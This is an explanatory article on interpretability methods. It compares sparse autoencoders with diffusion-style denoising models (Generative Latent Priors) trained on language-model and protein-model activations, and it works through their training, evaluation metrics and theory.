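# Denoising models of neural activations as an alternative to sparse autoencoders

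## What are sparse autoencoders and denoising models of activations?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and denoising models of activations are tools for studying the inside of a trained neural network, called the host model. Each tool is itself a neural network, which researchers train on numbers recorded from the host model while the host model stays frozen. Both tools are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers in this field have used SAEs widely since 2023 and began using denoising models on the activations of language models in February 2026.

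### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the host models here are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of $d$ numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, and both add their output to what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

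$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the components have written so far. This running vector is the residual stream. An activation, in what follows, is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. It has 2,048 numbers in the smaller of the two Llama language models that come up later and 4,096 in the larger. ESM-2, a family of protein language models, works on chains of amino acids instead of text, so it has one activation per amino acid, with 320 numbers in a small version and 1,280 in a bigger one. Its training hides about 15% of the amino acids in a protein and has the model predict them from the rest, as *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model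 Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Taking an activation's numbers one at a time is a poor way to find out what it encodes. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The problem is worse in the residual stream, because no operation there treats the individual coordinates as special. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would give the same model with entirely different coordinates.

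One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being about baseball, that the network represents as a direction in activation space. Only $d$ directions can be perpendicular to each other in $d$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. If features can overlap slightly, a network can therefore store far more than $d$ of them, and every neuron then has to help represent several features.

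In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks. They had a network store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When all five were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

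In the pentagon, superposition makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours appear to be active at $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ and the two far ones at $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative values, and a small negative offset added before it can remove the positive ones as well. This filtering fails if several features are active together and their overlaps add up, so superposition is useful only when features are rarely active.

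Researchers don't yet know how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and point to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

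### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis is right. An activation is then a sum of a few directions out of a very long list, and the task is to recover the list. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had worked on this problem, under the name of sparse coding or dictionary learning, since the 1990s. An SAE is a version of it that is cheap enough to run on a language model. It is a network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with $h$ for the activation,

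$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder turns the $d$ numbers of $h$ into $n$ feature strengths $z$, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction of the dictionary, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by their strengths, to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

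$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Training uses no labels, so people assign a meaning to each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

In a made-up example, a sparse autoencoder with five features receives the three-dimensional activation $h = (1.28,\ 1.54,\ 3.00)$. To keep the arithmetic short, the offsets are zero and the encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each dictionary direction.

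| Feature | Direction | Dot product with $h$ | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("baseball") | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 ("past tense") | (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | 3 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | −1.54 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −3.32 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the decoder returns $2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3\,(0, 0, 1) = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 3.0)$. The squared error is $0.08^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.01$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the loss is 0.51. The description "baseball at 2, past tense at 3" is short and nearly exact, and no single coordinate of $h$ would have provided it. The second coordinate, for example, changes with four of the five features.

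The penalty has a side effect. Lowering the strength of feature 2 from 3 to 2.95 adds 0.0025 to the error and takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the loss falls although the reconstruction is worse. Across a whole training run this shrinks every strength below its proper value. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values:

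$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 .$$

With $k = 2$, features 1 and 2 in the example stay at full strength, and the loss is just the error of 0.01. The researcher now sets the number of active features directly instead of indirectly through $\lambda$.

SAEs quickly grew in size. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also addressed the problem of polysemantic neurons. By May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On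 average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, among them one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reached 16 million features on GPT-4. SAEs also have well-documented failings, such as learning different dictionaries from different random seeds, and these are part of why people look for alternatives.

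### Learning the distribution instead

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead mix an activation from the host model with random noise and train a second network to predict the original activation. The noise destroys some of the information, so the second network can do this well only if it has learned which activations the host model tends to produce, or in statistical terms, their distribution. It can then also generate a new, realistic activation by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion image generators work on the same principle, though the training method here is a close relative called flow matching.

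Luo and colleagues call their denoising model a Generative Latent Prior, or GLP. They trained it on one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of Llama models, the same kind of data used to train SAEs. The GLPs for the smaller Llama have between 3 and 24 layers, whereas an SAE has one encoding layer. To extract features, they feed a slightly noised activation into the trained GLP and record the values of its hidden units. They call each hidden unit a meta-neuron and treat it as a candidate feature of the host model. One meta-neuron is most active on text about baseball. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) applies the method to ESM-2.

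Luo and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that existing techniques, including SAEs, "rely on strong structural assumptions", and that a generative model can find structure without them. Hinjos and Urcelay go further and describe a GLP as "imposing no assumptions". The argument has some merit, because an SAE can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, whether or not the host model works that way. The denoising objective doesn't require a sum or a small number of directions. But the step from the denoising model to the meta-neurons seems to add a different assumption, that a concept will show up in a single hidden unit. The claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to be tested.

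### Two neighbouring lines of research

Some researchers train SAEs on diffusion models, such as text-to-image systems, to find out what concepts those models use. Luo and colleagues instead use a diffusion model to study an ordinary language model, which generates text from left to right.

Diffusion language models also differ from GLPs. They generate text by starting from a sequence in which all or most tokens are masked and filling in the masked positions over many rounds. Their noise is the masking, whereas a GLP removes random numerical noise from a vector and cannot generate text. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, so it is an SAE study on an unusual kind of language model.

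### Earlier generative models of networks

Luo and colleagues describe GLP as a "meta-model", a network trained on the internals of another network, and trace such models back to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most recent meta-models are trained on weights, the fixed parameters of a network, usually to generate new weights without ordinary training. Peebles and colleagues (2022) and Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers, and Erkoç and colleagues (2023) did it for networks that each encode a three-dimensional scene.

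Weights are difficult to use as training data because each example is a network that must first be trained. Reordering a network's hidden neurons also doesn't change what it computes, so very different lists of weights can describe the same function. Activations avoid both problems, since running a document through the host model once produces an activation for every token, always in the same coordinates.

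Diffusion models of activations also existed in computer vision. Li and colleagues (2024) and Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activations of DINO, a network that encodes images, to generate pictures. The sampled activations served either as a guide for an image generator or as the space in which the generator works. Luo and colleagues use the samples mainly to check quality, and use the trained denoising model itself to correct edited activations and supply features.

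### Probes and AUC

Meta-neurons and SAE features have so far been compared mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's internal values. A 1-D probe uses the value $z_i$ of a single unit and estimates the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(w z_i + b)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. A dense probe uses all units together. Gao and colleagues ran 1-D probes on every feature of their SAEs for 61 yes-or-no tasks and recorded the best feature for each task. Luo and colleagues use 113 such tasks.

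The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose unit A has the values 3, 2 and 0 on three sentences about baseball, and 1, 1 and 0 on three sentences about other things. Of the nine pairs of a baseball sentence and another sentence, the baseball sentence has the higher value in six, and one is a tie, which counts half, so the AUC is $6.5/9 \approx 0.72$. Suppose unit B has the values 0, 1 and 3 on the same baseball sentences and 1, 0 and 1 on the others, which gives an AUC of 0.61. The sum of A and B is 3 for every baseball sentence and at most 2 for the rest, so a dense probe that adds the two units reaches an AUC of 1. A 1-D probe can't match this because the information is spread over both units and it uses only one.

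1-D probing therefore favors representations that put a whole concept in one unit. Gao and colleagues, who used the test themselves, warned that it "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". Probes also show only that a unit's value correlates with a concept, and a host model may well carry information it never uses. Meta-neurons have the added problem that they belong to a second network, so changing their values doesn't affect the host model unless someone builds a way to carry the change back.

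## How is a denoising model of activations trained, and does it learn the distribution?

Training a Generative Latent Prior (GLP) takes a large collection of activations and a source of random numbers. The training program adds the noise itself, so it has the correct output for every example and needs no labels.

### One training step

Luo and colleagues use flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity of a point that travels in a straight line from a piece of data to a piece of random noise. One training step on one activation goes as follows:

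1. Standardise the activation. From each coordinate, subtract that coordinate's average over the training data, and divide by its standard deviation. Call the result $z_0$.
2. Draw a noise vector $\epsilon$ of the same length from a standard normal distribution, and a noise level $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the two: $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$.
4. Give $z_t$ and $t$ to the network, which outputs a prediction $\hat u$ of the velocity $u = \epsilon - z_0$.
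5. Average the squared error $(\hat u - u)^2$ over the coordinates, and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

The velocity is the rate at which $z_t$ changes as $t$ rises, and it is the same everywhere on the line. To remove noise, one therefore moves against it. A step from noise level $t$ to a lower level $t'$ is

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat u\,(t' - t).$$

For example, if one coordinate is 1.2, its noise is −0.4 and $t = 0.5$, the mixture is $0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.4$ and the velocity is $-0.4 - 1.2 = -1.6$. If the network predicts this velocity exactly, one step to $t = 0$ gives $0.4 + (-1.6)(-0.5) = 1.2$, the original value. If it predicts −1.0, the squared error is 0.36 and the step ends at 0.9.

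In general the network can't predict the velocity exactly, because different pairs of value and noise can give the same mixture. A value of −0.4 with noise of 1.2 also gives a mixture of 0.4, but its velocity is +1.6. Even a perfect model therefore has a loss above zero. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average velocity over all the pairs that could have produced the mixture, weighted by their probability. That average depends on the other coordinates and on which activations are common in the host model, so the network has to learn the distribution of activations.

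Generation runs from $t = 1$ down to $t = 0$ in many small steps, and the network predicts a new velocity at each one. A single full step would always land on the average activation, because pure noise contains no information about any particular activation, so the best prediction at $t = 1$ is the noise minus the average. Hinjos and Urcelay see this in their protein models, where one-step samples bunch together and samples made with 1,000 steps spread out like the real activations. For the same reason, they caution that quality scores at low step counts mostly measure the error of the sampling procedure. Luo and colleagues use 1,000 steps to measure quality and 20 for most other purposes.

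### The network, the data and the cost

A GLP is a stack of MLP blocks modelled on those of Llama 3. It has no attention because, like an SAE, it handles one token's activation at a time. It therefore learns the distribution of single activations, but not how the activations of neighbouring tokens are related.

The network works with vectors twice as wide as the activation, which means 4,096 numbers for the smaller Llama (Llama1B), and each block has twice as many hidden units again, 8,192. If $x$ is the vector that enters a block, hidden unit $i$ has the value

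$$\phi_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(m_i(t)\; w_i^{(1)} \cdot x\big)\;\big(w_i^{(2)} \cdot x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a).$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the layer is called SwiGLU. The weight vectors $w_i^{(1)}$ and $w_i^{(2)}$ each take a dot product with $x$, and the first product gates the second. The factor $m_i(t)$ depends on the noise level, because the network should predict a different velocity for the same vector if it is 10% noise than if it is 90% noise. The block then maps its hidden values back to 4,096 numbers and adds them to $x$. The values $\phi_i$ are the meta-neurons, and the largest Llama1B model has $24 \times 8{,}192 = 196{,}608$ of them.

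In early experiments, Luo and colleagues found that a GLP generates poor activations unless it is wide relative to its input, as Li and colleagues (2024) had found for image activations. This is probably because the target velocity contains the noise, which fills every dimension of the space, and a network narrower than the activation cannot pass all of it through.

The training activations come from running the host model on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Luo and colleagues cut documents at 2,048 tokens and use every position except the marker that opens the document. The activations are taken from layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B and layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Llama Frechet Distance Reference Activations*). At two bytes per number, a billion activations of Llama1B would fill about 4 terabytes. To avoid storing them all, one process runs the host model and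 fills a fixed-size buffer, while another trains the GLP on the buffer's contents and then empties it.

Luo and colleagues went through the data once, in batches of 4,096, for about 244,000 updates. Each model trained on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the longest run took 5.6 days. For Llama1B they trained GLPs with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks, which have between 0.5 and 3.3 billion parameters. For Llama8B they trained one, with 6 blocks and 3.4 billion parameters. This is a modest amount of compute for a laboratory, but the GLPs are large for their purpose. The biggest one for Llama1B has more than twice as many parameters as Llama1B itself, and about 33 times as many as the SAE they compare it with.

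A GLP normally covers one layer of the host. Luo and colleagues also trained a variant on all 16 layers of Llama1B, giving it the layer number as an input along with the noise level. On the middle layer, its samples are somewhat further from real activations than those of a single-layer model (a Fréchet distance, explained below, of 0.66 against 0.55). That loss may well be acceptable to someone who wants to follow a concept across the host's layers, because one network replaces 16.

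Hinjos and Urcelay used almost the same training recipe for proteins. Their hosts are the ESM-2 models with 8 million and 650 million parameters, and they took activations after layers 4 and 18 respectively because an earlier project, InterPLM, had published SAEs for those layers. The activations come from 5 million random proteins in the UniRef50 database, with 100 million activations for each host and a second set of 500 million for the small one. The test proteins came from another database, Swiss-Prot, but about 98% of them are also in UniRef50. Hinjos and Urcelay removed these from the training set to avoid testing the GLP on activations it was trained on. The largest GLP for the small host has 80 million parameters, ten times as many as the host.

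### Comparing generated and real activations

Nobody can tell by looking at 4,096 numbers whether they make a plausible activation. Luo and colleagues therefore compare 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones, each from a different document, by their Fréchet distance. With means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for the real and generated sets, it is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

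For a single coordinate, this distance reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two finite samples of real activations also differ a little, so even a perfect model would only get down to the distance between them. The SAEs can't generate activations from noise, so Luo and colleagues use them to reconstruct real activations, then compare the reconstructions with real ones.

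| Host model | Compared with real activations | Distance | Floor | Distance ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1B | SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 0.22 | 9.0 |
| Llama1B | GLP, 3 blocks | 0.68 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| Llama1B | GLP, 24 blocks | 0.53 | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| Llama8B | SAE reconstructions | 6.91 | 2.60 | 2.7 |
| Llama8B | GLP, 6 blocks | 5.93 | 2.60 | 2.3 |
| ESM-2 8M | GLP, 24 blocks, 100M activations | 3.88 | 0.96 | 4.1 |
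| ESM-2 8M | GLP, 24 blocks, 500M activations | 2.58 | 1.07 | 2.4 |
| ESM-2 650M | GLP, 24 blocks, 100M activations | 1,227 | 318 | 3.9 |

Distances from different hosts aren't comparable, because they depend on the size and scale of the activation space. Hinjos and Urcelay therefore divide each distance by its floor. Their best models' distances are 2.42 times the floor for the small host and 3.86 times for the large one. The difference is probably due to the amount of data, since the small host's ratio is 4.06 with the same 100 million activations as the large one. The ratios also depend on sample size, because a larger sample lowers the floor and so raises the ratio for the same model.

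Luo and colleagues write that the GLP achieves "much lower" Fréchet distances than SAE reconstructions. This is true for Llama1B, but for Llama8B the difference is only 14%. They also consider the comparison generous to the SAE, which starts from real activations. But the Fréchet distance also puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because it penalises missing variance. SAE reconstructions tend to vary less than real activations because they leave out whatever the dictionary fails to capture, and an SAE, unlike a generative model, isn't trained to match the spread of the data.

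A bigger problem is that the Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. Suppose a coordinate is always −1 or +1, with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a Fréchet distance of zero from it, yet 38% of the normal distribution's samples lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where the coordinate never falls. Similarly, samples from a multivariate normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the Llama activations should have a distance close to the floor of 0.22. That would be better than every GLP in the table, although such a model would capture no structure beyond pairwise correlations.

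Luo and colleagues do not include this baseline. It would be easy to add, because they have released their code and the real activations they use as the reference. The paper has since appeared at ICML 2026, and its abstract there makes the same claims as the February preprint.

For the second check, Luo and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plot real and generated activations of Llama8B along the top two. With few sampling steps, the generated points cover only part of the region that the real points occupy, but from about 20 steps the two sets look alike. A plot can reveal clusters or gaps that the Fréchet distance would miss, but this one covers only 2 of 4,096 directions. The check is also easy to pass, since Luo and colleagues find in the appendix that the SAE's reconstructions are just as hard to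 tell from real activations when plotted. These two checks therefore give only weak support for describing GLP samples as "near-indistinguishable" from real activations.

### Putting reconstructions back into the host model

A more demanding test replaces the host model's activations with reconstructions and measures how much worse the model then predicts the next token. Researchers already use this test for SAEs. To get a reconstruction from a GLP, Luo and colleagues mix the real activation half and half with noise ($t = 0.5$) and have the GLP remove the noise in 20 steps. They do this for all tokens except special markers, in 2,048 text sequences that neither the GLP nor the SAE was trained on.

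Llama8B's loss rises by 0.0513 when its activations are replaced with the GLP's reconstructions, and by 0.1976 with the SAE's. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) rises by 5% and 22%. Luo and colleagues find this surprising because a GLP is not trained to reconstruct. They suggest that the SAE trades accuracy for sparsity and its reconstructions fall outside the activation manifold, the region of activation space where the model's activations actually lie, while the GLP produces slightly altered but realistic activations.

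Repeating the test without retraining either tool on Llama8B-Instruct, a version of the host further trained to follow instructions, gave increases of 0.0860 for the GLP and 0.2224 for the SAE. The GLP still does much better, but the change of host affects it more. Its increase is about two thirds larger than on the original host, while the SAE's is about an eighth larger.

This is better evidence than the Fréchet distance, since a host model would presumably react badly to activations with the right covariance and the wrong details. But the SAE and the GLP reconstruct the activation from very different information. The SAE uses a short list of active features, while the GLP receives a noisy copy of the entire vector. After standardisation the signal and the noise have equal variance at $t = 0.5$, and by a standard result of information theory each coordinate can then carry at most half a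 bit. The limit for 4,096 coordinates is therefore 2,048 bits, and less if the coordinates are correlated. An SAE that picks, say, 50 active features out of 131,072 needs about 640 bits to specify which ones, plus 400 if it stores each strength in 8 bits. On these assumptions the GLP may have up to twice as much information. More importantly, the experimenter sets the amount by choosing $t$. At $t = 0$ the GLP would return the activation unchanged and the loss wouldn't rise at all, just as an SAE does better when it may use more features.

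So the result can't establish that a GLP reconstructs better than an SAE in general. It does show that the network can denoise heavily corrupted activations well enough for the host model to work almost normally, but not how much of that ability comes from having learned the distribution in detail. A linear filter built only from the mean and covariance would also remove some of the noise, so its score would be the natural baseline.

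### How the loss falls with compute

Luo and colleagues measure the compute of a training run as $C = 6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP), where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of activations seen so far. For each amount of compute they take the lowest loss that any of the four Llama1B models reached, and fit the curve

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\; C^{-0.169}.$$

The constant 0.52 is the estimated error that would remain with unlimited compute, because many different pairs of activation and noise give the same mixture. The other term is the error that more compute can remove. It is proportional to $C^{-0.169}$, so halving it takes about 60 times as much compute ($2^{1/0.169} \approx 60$).

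The largest Llama1B run has $N = 3.3 \times 10^9$ and $D = 10^9$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The curve predicts a loss of $0.52 + 0.24 = 0.76$ for this run. With 60 times the compute, the loss would be about 0.64, but training would take one A100 around 11 months at the speed of the longest run. Every model goes through the data only once, so the loss at each step is measured on activations it hasn't trained on, and memorisation can't explain the decline. The floor of 0.52 is less certain because it is well below any loss the models reached.

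To see what 0.76 means, compare a network that always predicts zero. Its error is the average of $(\epsilon - z_0)^2$, and since noise and activation each have a variance of 1, that comes to 2. Hinjos and Urcelay use the same reference point. It is a very low bar, however. The loss of the best predictor that uses only the mean and covariance can be worked out exactly, and it makes a fairer one. Along a principal direction in which the standardised activations have variance $\lambda$, the error that remains at noise level $t$ is $\lambda / \big((1-t)^2 \lambda + t^2\big)$. Averaged over all noise levels, this is $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the loss over all $d$ directions is

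$$L_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sqrt{\lambda_i}.$$

If the coordinates were uncorrelated, every $\lambda_i$ would be 1 and the loss would be 1.57. Correlations lower it. For example, if all the variance were spread evenly over 23% of the directions, the linear predictor would also reach 0.76, and the GLP would have learned nothing beyond the covariance. Real activations are probably less concentrated than that, in which case the GLP has learned more. But Luo and colleagues don't report the $\lambda_i$, so the gap between its loss and $L_{\text{linear}}$ is unknown. A loss clearly below $L_{\text{linear}}$ would be direct evidence that a GLP has captured structure beyond the covariance, and the Fréchet distance can't provide such evidence.

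The protein models also improve with compute. Hinjos and Urcelay trained eight GLPs on the small host, with four depths and two amounts of data. As compute increases, the losses fall from 1.017 to 0.835 along a single curve, so the loss seems to depend on total compute rather than on how it is divided between depth and data. The curve's exponent is about 0.056, compared with 0.169 for Llama, so the protein models seem to improve much more slowly. However, Hinjos and Urcelay treat the fit as descriptive because their range of compute is too narrow to estimate a floor for the loss.

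The missing floor may account for most of the difference. A power law without a floor, drawn through the smallest and largest protein runs, has an exponent of 0.055, almost exactly the reported value. The same calculation for the Llama curve, using the end points of the smallest and largest models, gives 0.06. If the protein models had the Llama floor of 0.52, their exponent would be about 0.13. These numbers are therefore not good evidence that protein activations are harder to learn.

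Luo and colleagues call the diffusion loss "a reliable proxy for downstream utility", since probe scores and corrected edits also improve as it falls. In the protein grid, however, a lower loss doesn't always mean better samples. The model with 24 blocks trained on 100 million activations has a lower loss than the one with 3 blocks trained on 500 million (0.924 against 0.946) but a higher Fréchet distance (4.06 times the floor against 3.33), so more data helped the samples more than one would expect from the loss.

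### Other generative models of activations

Several other groups trained generative models on language-model activations in 2026, mostly to change the host's output. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses flow matching on the residual stream, but its model receives a plain-language description, such as "Be helpful", and learns which activations go with it. A small frozen language model turns the description into vectors, and a transformer takes these in through attention, together with the layer and token position. The model was trained on about 270,000 labelled examples, far fewer than a GLP's billion activations, and the hosts are three instruction-following models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

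UniSteer can also classify an activation. For each candidate label, it runs the activation part of the way towards noise and back under that label, then picks the label with the smallest reconstruction error. It's not obvious why this should work, because if the steps are small enough, running the flow backwards and then forwards under the same label returns the starting point exactly, whatever the label. The errors that Shi and colleagues compare must therefore come from the finite size of the steps, and are at best an indirect sign of how well a label fits.

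Other methods don't start from noise. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a flow that carries activations from long-winded chains of reasoning to those from concise ones. It identifies two obstacles to training. A few activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and dominate the vector's length, and the learned velocity is close to zero in some zones between the two groups, so points there hardly move. Standardising each coordinate, as Luo and colleagues do, should help with values that are consistently large. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder instead of a flow and treats the activation manifold as the set of points that the decoder can produce. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) is about forecasting a language model's activations before the first token of its answer, which involves the relationship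 between tokens that a GLP leaves out.

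## Why should a network that removes noise learn meaningful features?

The theory of denoising gives good reason to expect a GLP's output to depend on which features are present in an activation, even though its training uses no list of concepts and doesn't reward interpretable hidden units. There are much weaker reasons to expect any single hidden unit to track one of those features.

### The best denoiser returns an average

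Many clean activations can lead to the same noisy one, so the best guess under squared error is their probability-weighted average. For example, if a clean value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing either 0 or 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean and write it $\mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z_t]$.

A GLP predicts a velocity instead, but each quantity determines the other. Because $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, the velocity $\epsilon - z_0$ equals $(z_t - z_0)/t$, and the best prediction of it is

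$$u^*(z_t, t) = \frac{z_t - \mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z_t]}{t}.$$

*Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025), a paper on image generation, gives the full set of conversions between clean data, noise and velocity. They imply that the velocity loss is the squared error of the clean estimate multiplied by $1/t^2$, a factor of 100 at $t = 0.1$ and 4 at $t = 0.5$.

The posterior mean also has a geometric meaning. Let $p_t$ be the density of the noisy activations. Each clean activation contributes a bell curve centred on $(1-t)z_0$ with standard deviation $t$, and the logarithm of that curve has slope $((1-t)z_0 - z_t)/t^2$ at the point $z_t$. Averaging these slopes over the possible clean activations gives the slope of $\log p_t$, and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

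$$\mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z_t] = \frac{z_t + t^2\, \nabla \log p_t(z_t)}{1-t}.$$

The gradient $\nabla \log p_t$, known as the score, points in the direction in which the density of noisy activations increases fastest. Apart from a rescaling, the best denoiser therefore moves each activation towards denser regions. Because the formula contains only the density of the noisy data, it is also useful outside machine learning. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists use it to correct estimated effects of gene variants without knowing how the true effects are distributed.

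Vincent (2011) connected denoising with estimating the score. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, then proved that a denoiser with enough capacity and data returns the weighted average, whatever its architecture. They also showed that training with a little noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is nearly the same as training without noise and adding the penalty $\sigma^2 \lVert \partial r / \partial x \rVert^2$, where $r(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$. The penalty makes the output less sensitive to the input. The reconstruction error counteracts this only along directions in which real data vary, because the network must still produce different outputs for neighbouring data points. As a result, the trained network's output changes when the input moves along the data manifold but barely changes when the input moves away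 from it.

Learning to remove noise needn't produce anything like a concept. If activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, the ideal denoiser would be the linear predictor already described, which uses only their mean and covariance. A denoiser needs something more like a concept detector only if the activations have structure beyond their covariance, such as features that are absent from most tokens.

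### A rare feature in one dimension

In a made-up example, a feature is active on 1% of tokens. The clean value $z_0$ is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so the posterior mean is simply the probability that the feature is active. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of this are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{(1-t)\,z_t - (1-t)^2/2}{t^2}, \qquad p = 0.01.$$

The first term is −4.6 and reflects how rare the feature is. The second is the evidence from the noisy value. The logistic function converts the log-odds into a probability, so the best denoiser has exactly the form of a 1-D probe, $\sigma(w z_t + b)$. Its slope is $w = (1-t)/t^2$, which is 90 at $t = 0.1$ and 2 at $t = 0.5$. The best denoiser is therefore a soft threshold detector for the feature, even though the denoising task uses no labels.

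The table compares this detector with the best linear denoiser. The 50% point is the noisy value at which the feature is as likely to be active as not.

| Noise level $t$ | Average $z_t$ when active | 50% point | Chance that an active feature passes it | Velocity loss, best linear denoiser | Velocity loss, best denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
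| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 21% | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.002% | 0.0392 | 0.0390 |

At $t = 0.1$ the detector is almost perfect and removes nearly all the loss that a linear filter leaves. At $t = 0.5$ it is nearly useless. An active feature then has an average noisy value of 0.5, far below the 50% point, and that value raises the estimated probability that the feature is active from 1% to only 1.6%. Training on such data would therefore push a network strongly toward building the detector for low noise, but hardly at all for high noise.

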